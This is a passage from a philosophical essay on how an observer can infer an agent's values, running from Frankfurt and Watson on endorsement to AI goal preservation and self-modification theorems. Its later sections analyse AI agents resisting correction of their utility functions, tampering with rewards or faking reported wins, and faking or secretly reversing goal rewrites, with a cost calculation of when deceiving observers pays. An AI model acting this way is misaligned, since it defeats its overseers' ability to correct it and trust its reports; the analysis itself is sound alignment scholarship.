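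An observer could try to count only regret that comes from better information, not from new values. Suppose the observer could interrupt the machine after it had picked S but before it rewrote its goal, show it that S would produce no paperclips while K would produce 800, and let it choose again. If it switched to K, S was probably a mistake. If it stuck with S, a misunderstanding would be less likely, and the observer might suspect that paperclips had only ever been a means to something else, such as filling customers' orders.

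With people, it is harder to tell whether someone has learned something or come to value something new. Mr Stevens may have discovered in old age that he had loved Miss Kenton all along, or he may have come to love her in memory. The Cornell students spent about an hour considering hypothetical pensions, and for more than a third of their revisions they said the questions had changed what they wanted.

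## Does reflective endorsement show what an agent values?

The woman who runs and eats cake may have her own view about whether her craving for sugar is one of her goals. If she weighs the craving against her concern for her health and wants to act on the concern, then she values health according to the endorsement test, however much cake she eats. As with felt regret, an observer has to assume that she is sincere. The observer also has to assume that the desires she approves of are a better guide to her values than the desires she merely has, and philosophers disagree about why they should be.

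### Willing and unwilling addicts

The best-known account comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He gives special weight to second-order volitions, which are wishes for a particular desire to be the one that leads to action.

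Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In Frankfurt's terms, they have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might even make sure that he couldn't get it.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

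- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He hates his addiction, struggles against it and wants the desire to refrain to win.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

All three addicts take the drug when the craving comes, so the choice test can't distinguish them. Frankfurt distinguishes them by their second-order volitions. The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain, which makes it "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own. An observer may be able to tell him from the willing addict without relying on what he says, because he would presumably accept a cure and the willing addict would refuse one.

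Frankfurt was trying to explain free will, and he grants that both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally his. An observer who goes further and concludes that this addict values being sober and doesn't value the drug needs a reason to treat the second-order volition as decisive.

### Watson's objection

Watson replied in 1975 that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without giving any of them authority over the rest. Suppose the smoker wants her wish to quit to win, but she also admires people who live for the moment and wants her craving to win. She now has a conflict at the second level as well as the first. A third-order desire could settle it, but she might have conflicting third-order desires too, or might not care which of her second-order desires prevails.

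Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty and argued that the series ends when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, because she has decided that no further question remains. Watson answered that if this only means she refuses to go further, it is arbitrary. If decisive commitment involves more than that, the commitment gives the desire its authority, and the levels of desire are irrelevant.

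Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. Someone's values are the ends and principles she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. Appetites, emotions and upbringing can make her want things she doesn't value. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, even though he sees no value in doing it.

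Two people can make the same choice and both approve of it, yet have different utility functions. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a man who has decided that a celibate life would suit him best. Both abstain and approve of abstaining, but only the second thinks he is giving up something good. An observer should therefore give sex a positive score in the second man's utility function but not in the first man's.

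We can test whether someone values what she desires by offering to remove the desire. The squash player would presumably be glad to lose his urge to hit his opponent. But Watson points out that people feel uneasy at the thought of losing their hunger and living on tasteless capsules, because they value having an appetite as well as satisfying it.

But Watson's account relies on cool moments, and he admits that a strong desire can temporarily change what someone judges to be worthwhile. Which moments count as cool is also disputable. DesRoches describes a disagreement about Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria and later regrets it in front of a mirror. Hausman supposes that Joe cares more about his health and appearance than about the pleasure of eating cake, so he truly prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. His attention shifts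 from the cake in the cafeteria to his waistline at the mirror. To conclude that Joe's regret reveals his true preference, an observer would have to show that he reasoned badly in the cafeteria.

DesRoches suggests looking for commitments that stay stable across such settings, that Joe thinks he has good reason to hold, and that he still approves of on reflection. Such a commitment to his health would be much better evidence of what he values than his mood at the mirror. DesRoches accepts that this approach won't cover every choice. If Joe were equally committed to being spontaneous now and then, for example, neither commitment would show whether today's lunch should be an exception.

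Reflection can also change the values it is supposed to reveal. Charles Taylor, in another essay in Watson's collection, describes a man addicted to overeating who can see his habit as degrading, or as a poor bargain that trades cake now for ill health and trouble with stairs later. Taylor argues that whichever description the man adopts will partly shape what eating means to him. Taylor also thinks one description can be truer to the man's situation than the other, so reflection isn't simply invention. But an observer who hears the man's conclusion can't easily tell how much of it was true before he started reflecting.

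### Frankfurt's later answers

Frankfurt's first reply, in the 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness", compares identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the total indefinitely, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop when she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Similarly, someone can commit herself to a desire because she is confident that further reflection wouldn't change her mind.

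This is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison is imperfect. A sum has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, so repeated checks are evidence of that total. The observer is still trying to find out, among other things, whether a person's desires have a corresponding correct answer.

Frankfurt later argued that someone identifies with a desire if she has it and is satisfied with it, meaning she has no interest in changing it. This avoids the regress, because being satisfied doesn't require a further desire or decision. But a person may also have no interest in changing because she is exhausted or depressed, and an observer would be wrong to take her resignation for approval.

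Frankfurt eventually separated identification from approval. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it came to mean accepting a desire as one's own, even if one disapproves of it or thinks it trivial. A man might accept that he is envious without thinking that envy is good. This may be a better account of which desires belong to him, but it makes identification less useful for finding out what he values. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, questions how far any of these additions solve the original problem.

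Watson also retreated in 1987, when he conceded that people can wholeheartedly do something they don't judge best because they find it fun or thrilling. A climber might think her time would be better spent with her children, yet go climbing without reluctance. Her judgement about what is best and her wholehearted involvement point to different values, and the endorsement test doesn't specify which of them counts as endorsement.

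Some people never settle such conflicts. Frankfurt treats wholeheartedness, the absence of ambivalence, as an ideal. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues against him by describing cases in which ambivalence makes a person's life go better. If the paper is right, an observer shouldn't assume that an ambivalent person hasn't finished reflecting. She may have finished and still have no single ranking of the things she cares about.

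### Would a better-informed self approve?

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999, first published 1989) uses second-order desires to define value. On his account, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and to value something is to desire to desire it. If an addict craves his high but wishes he didn't, he desires the high without valuing it.

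Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for this definition because he desires to desire the drug, yet it would be odd to say that he values it. A defender could reply that valuing something requires wanting to desire it for its own sake, and the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients. But this reply doesn't exclude someone who wants to feel a craving simply out of curiosity. Frankfurt's narrower notion of a second-order volition excludes both cases, because neither person wants the craving to lead to action.

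Lewis's definition also depends on which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He takes the ideal conditions to be those in which we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Ideal conditions matter because endorsement can rest on a false belief. For example, a man might want to stop loving coffee because he wrongly thinks coffee is damaging his heart. He would stop disapproving of this love if he knew the facts, so his disapproval is poor evidence that he doesn't value coffee.

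Richard Brandt had proposed a procedure for correcting such errors in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, without anyone using praise, blame or prestige to steer him. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. The coffee drinker's wish to be rid of his taste for coffee would presumably disappear. But desires may survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to their merits. A prejudice from early childhood may persist however often the person thinks about the facts, and thinking vividly about digestion might put someone off dinner parties.

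In Peter Railton's version, from his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", the better-informed self advises the actual one. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, so Railton counts clear fluids as good for him.

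Railton's adviser says what he would want Lonnie to want, which may differ from what the adviser wants for himself. Someone who knew every street in a city would have no use for a map, but he would still want his lost and ignorant self to have one. If an observer gave the actual person only what the informed person wanted for himself, the actual person would have no map.

### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

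Lonnie needs only a few facts about his body, but choosing between whole lives requires far more information, some of which may be available only to people who have lived those lives. David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), and Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), argue that there may be no single adviser who could understand all of it.

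Sobel considers someone who grew up in an Amish community and knows no other way of life. Part of what that life is like depends on not having experienced the alternatives, so an adviser who has already lived as a banker and a sailor can't experience it in the same way. We could imagine wiping her memory before each new life and restoring all the memories at the end. But she would then have the memories of a banker and a sailor when she compared the lives, and it isn't obvious that she would judge the Amish life fairly.

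The order in which an adviser learns about the lives may also matter. Suppose she has to compare life in a village with life in a city, and whichever she tries first gives her habits that make the second harder to enjoy. She rates the first life 6 and the second 4, whichever order she tries them in. The version of her that starts in the village and the version that starts in the city know the same facts about the two lives, but each sincerely recommends the life it tried first. We could average the ratings, which gives a tie at 5, but neither version thinks the lives are equally good. With ten lives to compare, there are over 3.6 million possible orders.

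Rosati doubts that the adviser would still speak for the person she is advising. How people respond to information depends on their character, and absorbing this much would probably change anyone's character. After imagining a thousand lives, someone shy and devoted to a few friends might become a detached judge of experiences, and her advice might suit her new character but not her original one. Sobel adds that the adviser might see her ordinary self much as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that such a life wasn't worth living.

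Railton's map example answers part of this objection, because the adviser can recommend friendship to the shy woman even if the adviser no longer enjoys it herself. The adviser needs to know what the shy woman enjoys and to care about giving it to her. The answer fails if the adviser's concern for the shy woman has changed along with the adviser's own tastes, and having more information does not guarantee that her concern will stay the same.

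Defenders of the idealised test can also require less information. Lonnie would still be recognisably the same person after learning about dehydration, and learning one medical fact would hardly change the coffee drinker, so the test is fairly reliable for everyday mistakes about means. It helps less when someone is deciding whether to become a nun, because the relevant facts include what it would be like to have a nun's values.

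If different orders of learning produce different advice, an observer could attribute a preference only where every version of the adviser agrees, as with an agent with incomplete preferences. The village and the city would then be unranked relative to each other, but both might rank above prison. This seems the most honest reply, although it could leave many options unranked.

In a 1996 paper, Rosati suggests letting the actual person help choose the ideal conditions. A hypothetical self's approval counts only if the person, thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances, would accept those conditions as a good test of what to care about. The shy woman could then refuse to be judged by the connoisseur. This requirement gives the hypothetical self some authority over her, but it makes the idealised test depend on the ordinary endorsement it was meant to correct.

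### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He paddles off to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. He concludes that he was too weak to do right, but then decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had handed Jim over.

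Huck's regret therefore doesn't favour either choice. His endorsement clearly favours turning Jim in, because he approves of the desire to do so and condemns the desire he acted on. Yet most readers think protecting Jim shows what Huck cares about.

Nomy Arpaly defends those readers in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). During the journey, Huck notices Jim's hopes, fears and kindness, and comes to treat him as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. Arpaly argues that Huck protects Jim in response to Jim's humanity, which is a good moral reason, and not out of squeamishness or a passing whim. On her reading, Huck's conduct expresses his values better than his opinions do, because his opinions came from a society that accepted slavery.

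Watson could try to accommodate the case, since he says that people can absorb an attitude from their upbringing without valuing what it favours. His example is someone who still recoils from divorce but no longer sees any reason against it. But Huck also sincerely judges that he has done wrong, and he has no rival principle to defend his action with.

Railton's test gives a better result here. Huck's disapproval depends on false beliefs about Jim and about slavery, and a better-informed Huck would very likely want the actual Huck to lie to the armed men. We expect this partly because of how Huck treats Jim. Someone who had felt nothing for Jim might learn the same facts and still turn him in. So an observer who uses Railton's test still needs evidence from the agent's conduct, including conduct the agent condemns.

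It is hard to say when conduct should override endorsement. Like Huck, the woman who eats cake acts against her judgement, but few people would say that eating it expresses her deepest values. Someone who firmly believes in racial equality but gives way to prejudice when he has to act on that belief also goes against what he endorses. Arpaly can distinguish him from Huck because Huck responds to a good moral reason and he doesn't. This distinction is plausible, but an observer who relies on it is using a moral view to decide what Huck values. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it would be of little use with an agent whose values might be nothing like ours.

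### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a very powerful AI should act on people's idealised endorsement instead of their present instructions. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and "were more the people we wished we were". It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

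Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if Fred only wants the diamond, a helper who knows this should give him box B. This case resembles Lonnie's, but Yudkowsky's proposal goes much further than Railton's because it also covers changes in people's characters. The phrase about "the people we wished we were" brings in something like Frankfurt's second-order desires, since the proposal would discount a man's desire for revenge if he wished he were less vindictive.

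Yudkowsky expected the predictions to be imperfect and named three ways they could go wrong. Spread means the AI can't tell which of several wishes a person would end up with. Muddle means the person's wishes would conflict. Distance means the present person would find the predicted wishes hard to recognise or understand. Sobel's and Rosati's objections fit this scheme fairly well, since different orders of learning produce spread and the shy woman's transformation into a connoisseur produces distance. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do less where these problems were severe, and to require more agreement to take an action than to rule one out.

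Yudkowsky's safeguards reduce the damage from a bad extrapolation, but the designers must still choose how to extrapolate: whose wishes to include, how much people should learn and in what order, and how far their characters may change. He proposed that the AI extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. But the AI needs a starting method to find out which method people would wish for, and more than one starting method may lead to the conclusion that people would wish for that same method.

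Suppose one method of reflection lets a person try a machine that produces intense pleasure, while another only lets her read about it and discuss it. After trying the machine, she might want nothing else and be glad she was allowed to use it. If she had only read about it and discussed it, she might want to keep away and be glad to have been protected from it. Either way, she would endorse both her conclusion and the way she reached it.

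Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson replied in 2013 that the objections to ideal advisers may not apply to coherent extrapolated volition, because it is a way of finding out about values and need not define them. The AI could consult many imperfect extrapolations, which would bargain with one another like members of a parliament. These would include both the woman who tried the machine and the woman who only read about it. The AI would then not have to rely on a single perfect adviser, and a compromise among many versions is less likely to be disastrous than obedience to one. The designers would still have to decide which versions to include and how many votes each should have.

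### Agents that approve of their own goals

What the unwilling addict endorses is informative because he disapproves of a desire he acts on. A coherent agent with one terminal goal has no such conflict. A paperclip maximiser asked whether it approves of wanting paperclips can judge only by how many paperclips would result. Wanting paperclips leads to more of them than wanting staples would, so it approves. Once it has become a staple maker, it judges by staples and approves of its new goal for the same reason.

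Watson's account of people helps explain why these answers reveal so little. He thinks that people usually start by asking what is worth doing. Their reasons for an action are also reasons to want the desire for it to move them to act. Because a person has several sources of motivation, she can approve of one over another. The machine's approval follows from its only source of motivation, its goal, whatever that goal is. The machine resembles the willing addict, who would try to revive his craving if it faded.

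Idealising the machine doesn't help, because a better-informed paperclip maximiser would find better ways to make paperclips, and a better-informed staple maker better ways to make staples. Each would advise its ordinary self to keep its goal, unless merely having that goal got in the way of achieving it. An observer trying to extrapolate the machine's volition would therefore first have to decide whether to start from before or after the switch. An agent with inconsistent preferences could pose a similar problem if there were several ways to make them consistent and the resulting agent would approve of whichever one was used.

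Endorsement can still settle a conflict within one agent at one time. If, before the rewrite, the machine would switch from S to K after seeing what each produces, then choosing S was a mistake by its own standards. The smoker's wish to lose her craving is weaker evidence of the same kind, because she may be ambivalent or have picked up the wish from other people.

Endorsement can't settle a disagreement between the machine before the switch and the machine after it, because each judges by its own goal. Watson argues that people can't coherently disown all their ends and principles at once, because they can reject some only from the standpoint of others. The two machines share no ends from which to judge the dispute, so an observer who wants to rank their goals has to use a standard that comes from neither machine.

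People usually keep some values when others change, so they can use the values they kept to judge the new ones. But thorough conditioning could leave a person with no values on which to base an objection. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a society conditions people from birth to like their place in it. Watson asks whether its citizens might have exactly the desires they want to have. Anyone who thinks their approval of those desires should count for less has to look at how they came to approve of them.

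## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals keep them?

The paperclip machine would approve of either goal once it had that goal, but it has to decide about the rewrite while it still wants paperclips. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent in this position will normally refuse, and Bostrom later made the same argument. If they are right, an observer who has worked out what a capable agent wants today can expect it to want the same thing next year, and the machine's choice of option S is more surprising than it first looked.

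### The argument for goal preservation

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) illustrate the argument with an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and that is considering switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it usually keeps the old one.

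An agent would judge any argument for changing its goals by the goals it already has. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that is prompted to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can answer only by judging which goal would lead to more paperclips.

Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity and listed it with self-preservation and acquiring resources among the things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Omohundro called it a "drive", meaning only a disposition, although *Instrumental succession* records that some readers objected to the word because it implies desire. In this argument the agent keeps its goal purely as a means, so an observer who sees the agent guarding its code shouldn't conclude that it values the code for its own sake.

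The argument describes a tendency, and *Institutional AI* (2026) restates it as the claim that such instrumental goals are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. It is also easy to apply too widely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the parallel argument that capable agents will try to preserve themselves, and finds that it needs substantial extra assumptions. One problem is that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. This is also true of keeping a goal, since keeping her craving helps the smoker get cigarettes but works against much of what else she wants. So the argument supports keeping a whole utility function, with all its weights, rather than each goal within it, although the two are the same for a machine with a single terminal goal.

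Sharadin (2024) questions an earlier step, the idea that something "promotes" a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts of promotion and argues that accepting either undermines the alarming conclusions people draw from such arguments.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, stated Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for the conditions under which it fails. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its goal by choosing its current utility function again. The model allows the agent to make any rewrite at any time, which overstates what a real agent could do. That makes the model a severe test, because an agent that keeps its goal does so despite being free to change it.

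In a second version, the agent chooses its next policy directly. This is much like choosing a goal, because an agent can adopt almost any behaviour by choosing the right goal. For any policy, there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following it and zero otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann used much the same function as one of their degenerate explanations of the woman who runs and eats cake.

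Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it scores the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its later actions.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and foresees that it will act on whatever goal it adopts.

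If *u<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's utility function at step *t* and *h<sub>k</sub>* is everything it has done and observed up to step *k*, the hedonistic agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right],$$

and the other two maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right].$$

The factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The ignorant and realistic agents use the same formula but calculate the expectation differently. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, while the realistic agent uses the policies it will actually have.

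A third choice for the paperclip machine shows the difference. Under option B, it rewrites its goal so that every outcome gets the maximum score. It then has no reason to make anything, so it makes nothing. The table shows each outcome's score out of 1,000, the number of paperclips or staples the wire could yield.

| How the machine scores the future | K: keep the goal | S: switch to staples | B: full marks for everything |
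|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic, with later actions foreseen | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If the machine is hedonistic, it prefers S to K, because 900 staples score higher on the staple scale than 800 paperclips do on the paperclip scale. When we compared performance regrets, paperclips and staples had no common unit. Here they have one because the model requires every utility function to run from 0 to 1, but that unit is arbitrary. If we scored staples out of 2,000, S would drop to 0.45 and the machine would prefer K. Option B would still come first, because it scores 1, the maximum.

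An ignorant machine expects to make 800 paperclips whatever it does to its goal, so it is indifferent between the three options. A realistic machine foresees that it would make none under S or B, so it chooses K.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a program that plays chess by typing its moves and gets rewards for making legal moves and winning. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent enters the command, and then only has to prevent anyone from reversing the change. A realistic agent predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards, so it leaves its utility function alone.

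### What the theorems prove

The first theorem is about hedonistic agents. Whatever has happened so far, such an agent can do no better than to always choose the utility function that gives everything the maximum score of 1. This policy scores 1 at every step, so its total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues prove the theorem for an agent that overlooks how rewrites affect its later actions, but they note that it also holds for one that foresees this.

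The second theorem is that an ignorant agent is indifferent to rewrites. If two policies differ only in the rewrite they make at one step, the agent values them equally. It may therefore accidentally make itself useless, for example by damaging its own circuits. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs, utility function and available policies do not depend on past rewrites.

The third theorem is the one that supports Omohundro. Suppose a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy by its original utility function. Then for every step *t*, whatever the agent has observed,

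$$Q_1(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

Here *Q*<sub>1</sub> is the realistic value of an action under the original utility function, *h* is the history so far, π<sub>1</sub> is the original policy and π<sub>t</sub> is the agent's policy at step *t*. So every action the agent takes is as good, by its original goal, as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted well so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse, by the original goal, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the new policy has a lower expected score than the old one. An agent that is still acting well won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

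Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology for a realistic agent to do well by its original goal, since that is what it maximises. They also prove that no rewrite it chooses will undermine this. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proof shows only that at least one of the best policies makes no rewrites. The same is true for ignorant agents, which might still ruin themselves by choosing a different policy that they consider equally good. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

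The theorem applies only to situations that the agent's own actions bring about. Suppose the paperclip machine will never sell its wire. It could accept a new policy of making staples after selling the wire, because this makes no difference to its present goal. Thoma's definition of preference includes what an agent would choose in situations that never arise, and the theorem allows those preferences to change completely.

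The utility function can change too, as long as the agent's behaviour stays equally good. The agent could replace "make paperclips" with "do whatever a paperclip maximiser would do", or with a simpler rule that recommends the same actions and runs faster. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agents can make useful changes like this without anyone listing them in advance. It also means an observer who has seen no change in the agent's behaviour can't conclude that its utility function is the same.

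The agent must also care about the future. If γ were 0, the realistic agent would count only the current step, so it would have no reason to avoid a rewrite that took effect at the next step. For example, a machine that wanted only to make paperclips today would not object to wanting staples tomorrow. The model excludes this case by requiring γ > 0. It also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, so it doesn't cover a machine that misunderstands option S.

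Goal preservation can be a problem for the people who build an agent. If they give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. They might instead intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what they want. But an agent that scores the future by its current function will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may also stop exploring if exploring would lower its expected score.

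### Faking the result

An agent can keep its utility function and still fail to do what the function was meant to make it do. Everitt and colleagues caution that their realistic chess player, though it wouldn't change its own goal, might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Hibbard discusses an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about an imaginary "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change what it observes. Suppose an agent's utility is the reward it observes. With the box, it could observe a reward of 1 all the time. Let *P* be its probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it can get honestly if so. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because if the box exists the agent gets the full reward. Not using it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), which allows for the possibility that the agent could earn the full reward honestly if there is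 no box. The agent will therefore use the box if

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If *r* is 0.8, this means a probability above about 83%. The agent can become this confident by exploring, without ever having to change its utility function. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs.

Hibbard's solution is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and so judged that they were reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about how they are. He shows in two simple examples that an agent built on this principle doesn't delude itself, but he doesn't prove it for agents in general.

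Miller and colleagues interpret such cases differently. Suppose a machine has an internal gauge meant to measure its progress towards its goal, and it starts adjusting the gauge directly. In their view, the machine wanted a high reading all along and made progress only to get one, so its goal hasn't changed and we were wrong about what it was.

This may be the right diagnosis for some machines, but if an observer always gave it, nothing could refute the claim that agents preserve their goals. Any apparent change of goal could be explained by saying that the machine was pursuing a goal nobody had noticed, much as a dated utility function could make the switch to staples look consistent. The observer needs separate evidence of whether the machine was pursuing a high gauge reading all along. For example, before the machine could reach the gauge, someone could have offered the machine extra paperclips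 that the gauge wouldn't count in exchange for a few that it would. If the machine had accepted, a high reading was probably not its only goal.

### Rewrites that others can check

The third theorem relies on another assumption that often fails. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has rewritten itself, so nobody else can notice a rewrite and respond to it. Miller and colleagues describe what happens when other agents can.

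Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has enough wire for 800. A supplier who likes staples has enough wire for another 2,000 paperclips or staples, and will give it to the machine if the machine makes equal numbers of each from all its wire. The supplier won't accept a promise, knowing that the machine would use all the wire for paperclips once it had it. But if the supplier can read the machine's code, the machine can get the wire by rewriting its goal to making equal numbers of both. It can then make 1,400 paperclips and 1,400 staples. The machine therefore gives up its original goal, because doing so produces 600 more paperclips than keeping it.

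Miller and colleagues explain that the best course of action includes the rewrite itself. Otherwise the result looks paradoxical, because if making 1,400 of each is the best way to get paperclips, the machine should be able to do it without changing its goal. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner and a gun threatens to shoot someone, and destroy everything they value, unless their utility function changes. Pretending won't work, so by the victim's own values the best action is to change those values. In the 2021 paper about ecosystems, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, and the maximiser could plausibly agree.

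Miller and colleagues name three conditions that will probably hold in most cases where an agent rewrites its utility function. The agent expects the rewrite to be better according to its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, so that others would be afraid to attack it.

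Such rewrites can also help in bargaining. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. An agent that has rewritten itself to hate accepting less than 80 will probably get 80, but if both have done this, they get nothing. Rewriting itself to be incapable of lying also has a drawback for an agent, because if it stays silent about whether its castle is strong, everyone can infer that the castle is weak.

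An agent would usually do better still by faking the rewrite. If the paperclip machine could convince the supplier without really changing, it would make 2,800 paperclips. Suppose it would get no extra wire if caught, and the chance of being caught is *c*. Faking is then better than a real rewrite if

$$2{,}800(1-c) + 800c > 1{,}400,$$

which is true when *c* is below 70%. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to foresee this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also suggest that an agent could really change its goal but hide a program that later changes it back. After the rewrite, the agent would no longer want this to happen, and it would spend resources searching its own code for anything its earlier self had left there.

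A series of rewrites, each of which the agent agrees to, can leave it with a goal it would originally have rejected. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 1,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' current utility function, war scores 100 and giving in scores 500, so they give in, and the former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips.

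The agent could have prevented this by including in its first rewrite a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser has a similar worry, and it won't trust an ally whose new fondness for thumbtacks could easily disappear in the next rewrite.

Miller and colleagues expect the pressure on an agent to change its goal to depend on its rivals. An agent much more powerful than any other has little reason to change its goal to please others. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. If many agents compete fiercely, they might all end up with nearly the same utility function, one that helps them survive among the others, even if they started with very different goals.

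These rewrites make it harder to infer an agent's utility function from its past behaviour, although Miller and colleagues think observers could partly predict the changes, because they are meant to influence others. The changes can also be very misleading. A paperclip maximiser that expects to have enemies might give itself a visible hatred of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal. An observer who saw only the later agent would correctly conclude that it hated green paperclips, even though it had acquired that hatred to get more paperclips made.

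### Agents with inconsistent preferences

The argument for goal preservation also assumes that an agent's present preferences can rank the possible rewrites. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has some reason to break the cycle, because it risks being money-pumped. Miller and colleagues, following Omohundro, expect a somewhat irrational agent to make itself rational, since this would help it pursue almost any goal. They allow for exceptions if other agents would treat it worse for being rational, or if being irrational is part of its goal.

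The agent can break the cycle by dropping any one of its three judgements, and the result depends on which one it drops.

| Judgement dropped | New ranking, best first | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

Each ranking is stable because an agent that has adopted it will judge further rewrites by it and, in ordinary circumstances, keep it. Armstrong has discussed agents like this in terms of the stable preferences closest to their current ones. But here all three rankings are equally close by number of changes, because each reverses only one judgement. Reversing the judgement that the agent holds least strongly would require a way to measure strength, and no utility function fits the cycle.

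The agent can't settle the matter by its present preferences either. Suppose it expects the first rewrite to lead to A, the second to B and the third to C. It then prefers the first rewrite to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If it compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the one it considers last will win. A realistic agent with a utility function doesn't have this problem, because its scores don't depend on the order in which it considers the options.

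Whether breaking the cycle counts as changing a goal depends on how we divide the agent's behaviour into goals and mistakes. If its reward function ranks the options consistently and its planner produces the cycle, it can repair the planner and keep its goal. If the cycle is part of what it values, it has to give up some of its values to become consistent. We can't tell which is true from the choices the agent made before the change.

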